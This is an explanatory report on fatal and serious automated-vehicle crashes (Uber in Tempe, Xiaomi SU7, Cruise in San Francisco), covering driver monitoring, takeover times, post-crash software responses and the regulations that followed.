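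Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking could have acted independently, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was engaged. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. The companies solved both problems within nine months of the crash by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and setting priorities between the braking commands.

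Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, the car did not have to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

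Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. It also tested the system at the very edge of its range, since the pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph. But an outside test supports Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The factory system would therefore probably have prevented Herzberg's death.

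### What the operator was doing

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. Her personal phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed no interaction. Her defence later said she had been listening to the show, not watching it.

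An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to brake. Even the lower figure looks cautious. When the car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of collision, and full braking would have stopped it in about 22 metres. That leaves roughly 2.6 seconds at the car's speed. Street lights lit the road well enough to see her, and a police officer who later drove the same car along it at 5 mph could make out a stand-in from 194 metres. (An officer on such a test knows to expect somebody.)

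About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control within 3 seconds. But in the emergency, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Why people are poor monitors

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why a system like Uber's would fail, 35 years before the Tempe crash. She wrote about factories and power plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that same operator the tasks they cannot automate, mainly watching for failures and taking over when one occurs. As the automation improves, the operator steps in less often, but each intervention is more critical.

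Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent months watching a machine may have become a novice. The operator also lacks the current picture of the process that someone in active control builds up continuously. A takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong and the task demands more skill than usual.

Watching is also difficult because vigilance, the ability to keep looking for a rare event, declines with time. Citing laboratory work from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can effectively watch a source of information on which very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, the person cannot check each decision as it is made.

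Overtrust, a separate problem, means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. Investigators call the resulting neglect "automation complacency." Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The operator comes to believe, with each uneventful trip, that looking away has no consequences.

In Tempe, overtrust explains more than fading vigilance does. Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 15 minutes after the car reached public roads, well within Bainbridge's half-hour limit on vigilance. It happened one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue. By then she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The view from a moving car also changes constantly, even when the software needs no help, so it does not quite match the kind of display Bainbridge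 described.

Two field trials have measured the effect in ordinary drivers. In a month-long trial that the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2021, 20 volunteers drove cars with driver assistance. Those whose car could also steer itself were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people new to Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, each drove a Model 3 for a month, and together they covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on. Both samples were small and neither trial measured crashes, but both recorded drivers' behaviour as they got used to the technology, which a short simulator session cannot do.

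Bainbridge wrote that a failure that develops within a few seconds and without warning requires a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot build one and the cost of failure is unacceptable, they should not build the process. She also held that automatic systems should fail obviously, but Uber's car neither braked nor warned anyone for one second after it detected the danger.

### Cameras and steering-wheel sensors

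Driver monitoring is meant to keep the human attentive enough to intervene. A steering-wheel sensor detects either touch or the slight turning force of a resting hand. A camera, usually infrared so that it works at night, tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver's hands are off the wheel or eyes are off the road for too long, the car warns the driver, typically with increasing insistence, until the driver responds or the system shuts off.

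Uber's cars already had inward-facing cameras in 2018, but they only recorded, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video. A live system that sounded an alarm after 3 seconds of looking away might have changed the outcome. Vasquez's last downward look would have triggered it about 3 seconds before impact, nearly 2 seconds before the last moment when full braking could have stopped the car. It would also have sounded earlier, because seven of her 23 looks towards the console in the final three minutes lasted at least 3 seconds.

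A warning can change what drivers do without making them ready to act. The Tesla drivers in the 2024 IIHS study set off 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them with at least one hand on the wheel, because the sensor measured turning force on the wheel, not attention. Most responded within seconds. Over the weeks, they learned what the car required and let fewer warnings escalate, but they did not become correspondingly more attentive. Bainbridge had described the same effect in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

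Cameras are harder to fool with a token gesture, since the driver must at least face the road. But a driver can look straight at a pedestrian while thinking about something else, and gaze tracking alone can't detect this. Cameras are therefore better at catching gross neglect, such as watching a screen, than at ensuring a good response. They are still worth using, because gross neglect was the problem in Tempe.

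*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge's paper, makes a different criticism. It argues that specialists treat the variability of human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, but that it is also an asset, and few of their own solutions would work without it. The point applies to test drivers, whom Uber needed because people can cope with events that the software's designers left out, such as a pedestrian crossing mid-block. A monitoring system that checks only posture and gaze does not develop that ability.

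### Who took the blame

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's thin supervision of testing. The agency does not determine legal fault, but it ranked the operator's failure above Uber's by naming only the operator's as the probable cause.

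In *Death By Uber 4*, Green calls that ranking inexplicable. He argues that the NTSB named the supervisor as the cause even though it had recognised that repeating an uneventful route would make any supervisor less vigilant. In his view, the term "automation complacency" encourages this mistake by placing the fault in a person's mind.

The argument is strong against Uber but does not clear Vasquez entirely. She chose to stream a show, and company policy prohibited using a phone at the wheel. A tired operator whose attention drifted after 40 minutes of empty road would deserve more sympathy. Yet Uber had good reason to expect that some operator would do what she did. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its infrequent video checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

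Uber had also removed the most direct check on such behaviour. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second employee who noted unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave this task to the driver, on a tablet, so that it could put more cars on the road. The second employee would have been another observer and, as the NTSB noted, a reminder to the driver of what the job was. Although Vasquez was responsible for looking away, Uber was responsible for running its tests in a way that let one person's inattention kill someone.

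### Test drivers since 2018

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and to allow for pedestrians crossing mid-block. In the company's own simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Engineers had revised the software with this crash in mind, which weakens the result as evidence.

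Test drivers' working conditions also changed. Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. It limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 hours, and at first tested at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Pennsylvania's guidance of July 2018, which officials said the crash had significantly influenced, asked for a second operator or enhanced training above 25 mph. The AVSC's first guide, in 2019, covered the selection, training and oversight of test drivers. Uber sold the unit to another developer, Aurora. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that in April 2024 the agency closed its recommendation for a full safety management system at the unit.

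Drivers of Level 2 cars do a similar job with far less support. Professional test drivers now typically get weeks of training, work limited shifts and have someone checking the video. The owner of a car with driver assistance supervises it alone for the whole trip, and may have learned how to do so from the manual.

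## The Xiaomi SU7 crash, 2025: handing control back to a driver

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling on an expressway in Anhui Province, eastern China, with its driver assistance on. As it approached a closed stretch of carriageway, the car warned of an obstacle, and the driver took over about a second later. Roughly two seconds after that, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h and caught fire. The three university students inside died.

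The warning came too late for a human to use it well. The driver reacted faster than the average person in most experiments on the subject, so slow reflexes do not explain the crash.

### The last three seconds

The SU7 was the first car from Xiaomi, a smartphone maker. The car that crashed was running Navigate on Autopilot, which manages speed, lane changes and slip roads on highways, according to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*. This is a Level 2 system, so the driver had to supervise it throughout. Shen reported for the Chinese news site Jiemian that roadworks had diverted traffic into the opposite lanes. Caixin Global's *Deadly crash casts shadow over Xiaomi's EV ambitions* (2025) puts the crash at about 10:44 p.m.

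Xiaomi released some of the car's data on 1 April.

| Time | Event, according to Xiaomi |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 minutes before the crash | The driver switches on Navigate on Autopilot |
| Later in the drive | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| Alert | At 116 km/h, the car detects an obstacle, warns the driver and starts to slow |
| About 1 second after the alert | The driver takes over, steers 22 degrees left and brakes at 31 per cent |
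| About 2 seconds after | The driver steers 1 degree right and brakes at 38 per cent |
| About 3 seconds after | The car hits the barrier; its last recorded speed is 97 km/h |

The first two entries come from Fortune's *Xiaomi shares fall reports deadly SU7 EV accident* (2025), and the details of the driver's steering and braking come from the car-news site Carscoops. News reports differ on the total time. TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) reports at most three seconds between the alert and the impact, while KrASIA reports three seconds from when the driver took over.

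If the interval was three seconds, the car travelled about 90 metres after the alert. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 65 metres to stop from 116 km/h. If the SU7 had braked that hard as soon as it issued the alert, it could have stopped about 25 metres short of the barrier. If the driver had taken over a second later and braked that hard, the car would still have hit the barrier at about 35 km/h. These rough figures assume a dry road and brakes that reach full force at once.

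The driver braked at about a third of that force. The car slowed from 116 to 97 km/h in two seconds, a deceleration of 2.6 metres per second squared, which agrees with the logged percentages. A person who has just taken the wheel at night may well brake gently while working out where the road goes, and judging by the steering data, this driver also seems to have been trying to swerve.

The car's automatic emergency braking did not activate. According to TechNode, Xiaomi had set it to brake for a stationary vehicle at up to 120 km/h at night, but not for cones, barriers or guardrails, since reacting to those could cause false activations. At 116 km/h, the SU7 might therefore have braked hard for a parked lorry, but for the roadworks it depended on the assistance system's gentler slowing and on the driver. This version of the car had no lidar, which detects shapes in the dark more precisely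 than cameras or radar do, though nobody has shown that lidar would have changed the outcome.

### What Xiaomi has claimed and what officials have found

The place, the deaths, the fire and the roadworks are undisputed, but the account of the last seconds comes from Xiaomi, which faces possible liability and chose which data to publish. According to Gizmochina's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash kills three* (2025), Xiaomi had not yet had access to the wreck in early April 2025 but already believed the fire had probably started in the cabin, not the battery. That claim deserves less weight than the speed data, which Xiaomi had given to the police the day before publishing them.

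Xiaomi reported when the car alerted the driver but not when its sensors first detected the closure. Investigators of the Tempe crash obtained the detection time from that car's logs. The detection time for the SU7 would show whether its sensors detected the closure late or its software waited too long to warn the driver.

The city of Tongling set up an investigation team, but no official findings appear to have become public by late 2026. The public usually has no access to accident reports in China, according to Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, which concerns a later crash in Chengdu. An exception is the Jiangxi crash of October 2025, for which the press reported an official cause.

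TechNode points out that the driver could be held liable because every driver-assistance system then on sale in China was Level 2 or lower. At those levels the driver is formally still driving, so the alert was not a takeover request in the SAE sense. Xiaomi says the driver had been mildly distracted and had taken both hands off the wheel at some point in the eight minutes before the crash. An attentive driver might have noticed the roadworks before the car detected them, but how much sooner depends on the signs and lighting, which Xiaomi's data do not cover.

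### How long people take to resume driving

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest review of takeover experiments, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself, often playing a game or reading. Then an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears. The takeover time runs from that moment until the person brakes, steers or presses a button.

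The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

To find out what slows people down, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study, where little else differed.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
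|---|---|
| Larger time budget instead of a smaller one | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Looking at a screen without holding it | 0.29 s longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Audible alarm instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 s shorter |

(The results for closed eyes and for audible alarms come from five studies or fewer.)

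A person holding a phone has to put it down before taking the wheel, and a car at 116 km/h travels 43 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds. The review found no consistent effect of age. Older drivers may have slower reflexes but also respond more cautiously, taking over promptly even when they don't need to.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have a larger time budget, which is the time between the alarm and the hazard, because they check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. A long takeover time can therefore reflect careful driving, while a short one may only mean that the situation was urgent.

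Zhang and colleagues also found that experience shortens takeover times. This makes laboratory averages too low for ordinary driving, because most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a car owner may go months without an urgent takeover. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Simulators could make takeover times shorter or longer than in real cars. They could make them longer because people who know they cannot be hurt may feel less need to hurry.

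### Why an average makes a poor safety limit

At 116 km/h, a car covers 32.2 metres per second. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond travels 87 metres before braking and needs another 65 metres to stop. The total is 152 metres, which the car would cover in 4.7 seconds at its original speed. A designer who used the average takeover time might therefore give drivers 4.7 seconds of warning.

With that warning, a driver who responds in 2.7 seconds stops just short of the obstacle. A driver who takes a second longer hits it at 82 km/h, while one who responds a second sooner stops with 32 metres to spare. Fast responses offset slow ones in an average response time, but they do not prevent the crashes that slow ones cause.

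Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, but this measures how much the 520 averages differ from one another, so it does not show how much individual drivers differ within a group. However, they found that drivers' times varied more in conditions with longer average times.

To show how individual variation could matter, suppose, purely for illustration, that drivers average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and that their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses.

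| Driver | Takeover time | Distance needed to stop | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.7 s | 152 m | 4.7 s |
| Slower than 95 in 100 | 5.2 s | 232 m | 7.2 s |
| Slower than 99 in 100 | 7.0 s | 290 m | 9.0 s |
| Slower than 999 in 1,000 | 10.0 s | 387 m | 12.0 s |

In this example, about 41 per cent of drivers are slower than the average. With a 4.7-second warning, the slowest 5 per cent would hit the obstacle before touching the brake.

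The slowest responses in real driving are probably slower than those in the studies, which left participants who never responded out of their averages. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and they decline to recommend a general time budget from their data. But of the earlier reviews they summarise, one considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate.

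### Control after the takeover

A driver can take the wheel quickly and still drive badly, so detecting that a driver has touched the controls is not enough to establish that they are ready to use them. Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time, but they cite several studies in which drivers under pressure responded fast and then braked or steered violently. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of the research on driver behaviour, found that the time budget, practice, handheld tasks and failures without an alarm affect both how long a takeover takes and how well people drive afterwards. The type of alarm, the surroundings, trust in the system, fatigue and alcohol also affect how well they drive after taking over.

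In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this in real cars on a track. Their 76 participants supervised a very reliable driving system for about half an hour before it failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28 per cent) drove into the object while looking at it, and many had expected the car to deal with it.

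That experiment weakens the idea that attention alone makes a fast handover safe. It is also relevant to the SU7 crash, although the driver there did act, because a driver who has watched the system handle every earlier hazard has reason to hesitate before overriding it.

### Ten seconds and an automatic stop

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorway-type roads. When about 60 countries backed it, the trade site Highways News called it the first binding international regulation for Level 3 vehicles. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h.

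Regulation 157 calls the takeover request a transition demand. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the permitted road, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop by itself if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime and intensifies the warning. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before it begins to stop, except after a severe failure. It switches on its hazard lights and normally slows at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

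At 116 km/h, the car would cover 322 metres in those 10 seconds and another 130 metres while stopping. It therefore has to detect the need for a planned handover about 450 metres in advance. That is beyond the reliable range of most car sensors, so the car needs a map or a message from the road operator. A map is likely to omit newly placed roadworks.

The most important protection in Regulation 157 is therefore the requirement that, when a collision is imminent, the car carry out an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver, braking fully if necessary. This requirement is separate from the 10 seconds, which apply to handovers that can wait. A Level 3 car heading for the barrier in Tongling could not have satisfied the regulation by sounding an alarm and leaving the driver to respond.

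UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, the Level 2 technology closest to what the SU7 had. Countries adopted it in early 2024 and it was due to take effect that September, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*. The driver remains responsible throughout, so the regulation guarantees no handover period. The car must check that the driver is engaged, issue increasingly strong warnings if not, and stop if the driver fails to respond. The regulation also prohibits manufacturers from presenting the system in a way that leads drivers to overestimate it.

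These two regulations allow very different amounts of time to take back control, even though the drivers may be behaving in the same way. A Level 3 user who looks away is entitled to a warning and a car that keeps driving itself in the meantime, but a Level 2 driver who looks away is entitled to neither, even if the system has driven well for the past hour.

### Who is responsible during the handover

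The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the legal side of the handover by creating a role called the user-in-charge, a person who sits in a position to control an authorised self-driving vehicle but is not controlling it. While the system drives, this person cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or careless driving. They are still responsible for other duties, such as insuring the car and being sober enough to drive.

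The immunity continues for a limited period after a transition demand, then ends even if the user is still looking at a phone. Under the Act, the system must give the user enough time to prepare, must drive safely and legally during that period, and must deal safely with a user who fails to take over. Each vehicle's authorisation sets how many seconds the period lasts.

Someone who takes the wheel early becomes the driver immediately, so a user who responded after one second, as the SU7's driver did, would become legally responsible sooner than one who used the whole period. Courts can consider how little time a driver had, but a designer who wants calm handovers still has good reason to make the full period usable. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested these provisions.

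### China's response

In April 2025, less than three weeks after the crash, China's industry ministry summoned carmakers and told them to stop advertising driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving". It also restricted trials of unfinished features on customers' cars and tightened control over software updates for cars already on the road. These measures didn't guarantee drivers a minimum warning time before the system handed back control.

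A Chinese government guideline from September 2024 had already suggested at least 10 seconds between a warning and the driver's return to control, TechNode reports. The driver in Tongling had three. But a 10-second handover is useful only if the car can drive safely for those 10 seconds, and a Level 2 car that cannot deal with a barrier cannot do that when one is in its path.

The mandatory standards that take effect in 2027 came later. In June 2026, the standard for automated driving was still awaiting approval. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (Wang, 2026) reported that month that it set clearer safety minimums for each level and included user training to prevent misuse and excessive trust. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) also describes training and information for users as part of the standard.

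The fire also raised the question of whether people inside could open the doors. Xiaomi told reporters that all four doors had mechanical releases that worked without power. Hindustan Times reports that the ministry issued standards in January 2026 requiring mechanical releases both inside and outside, after several crashes drew attention to electrically operated handles.

### The UN's global regulation of 2026

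On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries approved identical rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for members to accept one another's approvals.

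Adoption doesn't make the rules binding everywhere. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement must begin its own national process and may report that it cannot incorporate the text. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules should take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the UN working party told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation 185, because the 1958 agreement gives its members six months to object.

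The new rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. They contain few fixed tests comparable to the 10-second rule in Regulation 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, they rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale, and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough). This approach can cover situations that test writers did not foresee, but authorities need the expertise to challenge a manufacturer's argument.

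The framework still includes handover. Drafting papers collected by GlobalAutoRegs refer to systems that may transfer control to a "fallback user". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group plans at least two more rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The rules do not cover driver assistance, so they would not have applied to the SU7.

### Can a handover be made safe?

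Zhang and colleagues think engineers can improve handover by giving drivers more time. They recommend longer-range sensors, messages between vehicles, and driver training. They also want to ban handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest that a mounted display may be safer. They think further work on the alarm would bring only small gains, because the kind of sound or vibration matters less than whether the driver is prepared.

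Trials at Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, led it to the opposite conclusion. In 2013, it let employees supervise a system that drove on motorways, and cameras recorded some of them neglecting the road, including one who fell asleep. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had abandoned features that required a driver to take over, because drivers who had lost track of their surroundings struggled to do so. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills supports this position.

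The evidence supports a narrower version of each view. A handover with 10 seconds or more can be reasonably safe if the car can also brake for emergencies and stop without help, because a driver who responds late then causes a delay or an awkward stop instead of a crash. Some risk remains, because the car may stop in a motorway lane. With three seconds or less, neither a better alarm nor a more attentive driver is a dependable safeguard, and the car should already be braking, even if it sometimes brakes unnecessarily.

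Regulation 157 applies this principle to Level 3 cars, but most drivers who use automation have a Level 2 system. In China, cars with combined driver assistance made up 70 per cent of new passenger-car sales in 2026, according to industry ministry figures cited in *UN adopts first global standard for automated driving as China expands role* (Zhang, 2026). Drivers of these cars may still have to take over without warning.

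## The Cruise pedestrian crash, 2023: when the automatic response caused further harm

A robotaxi has no driver to hand control to, so after a fault or a crash its software must determine how and where to stop. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software then triggered a pullover, and the car drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

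Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what employees knew and what they told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. Stanford CIS (2024) cautioned that Exponent's report is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. The speeds and timings in Exponent's report come from recorded data and deserve more trust than its opinions about what anyone could have avoided.

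### Two impacts in three seconds

The Cruise car, based on the Chevrolet Bolt, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated across Market Street. The woman was crossing on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled.

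Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from the two reports. This table follows his reconstruction and Exponent's figures.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan |
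| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 afterwards | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Moving | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

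The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route, so the car did not slow down even when the Nissan hit her in the next lane.

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have missed her by commanding the brakes 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people usually take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. On Exponent's figures, though, a driver who responded to the Nissan's collision in 2 seconds would have braked 0.9 seconds before impact and stopped before reaching her, while slower drivers in that range would have hit her.

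Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also criticises the car for speeding up earlier. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was still crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with California's rule that drivers slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. Later that month, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, citing two reported crashes and two public accounts of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

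### Stopping, pulling over or driving on

When something goes wrong, an automated car can keep driving, pull over or stop where it is. After a technical fault, Cruise's software chose among these options based on how much of its driving ability the car still had.

| Response | When Cruise's cars used it after a fault | When it can be the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Continue driving | The fault is minor, or stricter driving limits can compensate for it | The fault gets worse, or the car leaves the scene of a crash |
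| Pull over at the roadside | The fault threatens the car's ability to drive | Somebody is under the car or in the space it is moving into |
| Slow to a stop while steering away from places such as junctions | The main driving system has partly failed and a backup takes over | The backup cannot detect what is in the way |
| Stop quickly in the lane | The main driving system has failed completely | Fast traffic is close behind, or the car blocks an ambulance |

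According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software's response to a collision depended on who or what else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over, and in others it would stay still. It made an emergency stop after a more severe collision and pulled over to the outermost lane after a less severe one.

Pulling over is usually sensible after two cars scrape each other, since it clears the road and protects passengers from traffic behind. But after hitting a person, the car should first find out where that person is. An adapted form of the earlier threshold for intervening applies here. Let *q* be the probability that moving injures somebody, *M* the harm if it does, and *S* the harm from staying put long enough to check. The car should move only if *q* × *M* is less than *S*. If dragging a person is 10,000 times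 as bad as blocking a city lane for a minute, the car should stay unless the chance of dragging somebody is below 1 in 10,000.

When a car has just hit a person and lost track of them, the chance cannot be assumed to be that low. *S* is much larger on a motorway, so the same uncertainty might justify moving there, but the San Francisco street had a 25 mph limit. A car that waits can also still pull over a minute later.

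Koopman suggests that criticism over earlier cars stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. He gives no evidence that the designers reasoned this way.

### The information that was missing

The software classified the frontal collision with the woman as a side collision, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The collision detector located an impact using the positions that the tracking software had recorded just before it. The woman was lying low in front of the bumper, largely hidden from the lidar sensors except for one raised leg bent towards the next lane, and the tracking software recorded her position as beside the car.

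Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, which was an acceptable place to stop. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and the car moved off to find another. With correct information about either the point of impact or the lane edge, the car would probably have stayed still.

The software also had no record of where the woman was after the impact. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

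Cruise's software classified the woman only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. Changing classifications had been central to the Tempe crash, but Exponent found that in San Francisco they did not affect the decision to pull over. After a collision, the software treated every object as a possible person unless it was a motor vehicle or something similarly large. The software still needed her position, which a correct label would not have provided.

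A check for mechanical faults ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, so the wheels turned at different speeds, and the software stopped the car in response. Without this check, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to pull over.

### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona, and nobody was watching this car continuously. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for any human to approve or refuse the manoeuvre. Staff connected to its video and sound within 5 seconds of the impact, when the dragging had already begun. The car made its final stop less than 4 seconds later, and their video was apparently slightly delayed.

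A Cruise employee interviewed members of the remote team the following week. According to the notes, one had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, while another saw that the car was already pulling over. The notes do not fully support Koopman's inference that the team knew about the dragging almost immediately, because somebody can see a car pulling over without realising that a person is underneath. One of these two operators declined to speak to Quinn Emanuel, and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team had seen.

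The remote staff had more opportunity to help after the car stopped. A bystander called 911 two minutes after the crash, but Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Emergency workers arrived at about 9:37 p.m., eight minutes after the crash, and used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman. The remote staff had described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise took two hours to move it to the company's most serious category.

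*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving would have prevented the dragging. The argument is persuasive here because a camera showed the woman's legs and the car was already at the side of the road. But a remote worker would still have had to look at the right picture and interpret it correctly, and the later error in Austin shows that this is not guaranteed. A safer rule would keep the car still if the remote worker is unsure or doesn't answer.

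### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise manager messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees, including some senior leaders, knew this before the company briefed officials later that day. In the briefings, Cruise staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud. They had planned to show the video without explaining it and to answer any questions.

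Internet problems probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw it in full and discussed the dragging with Cruise. NHTSA received a copy within hours of its meeting, but Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports to the agency one day and ten days after the crash.

Cruise showed journalists a shorter video that left out the dragging, and told them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. Its communications staff kept making that claim after senior members of the team knew it was false. The staff were trying to correct early reports that had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan.

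California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere.

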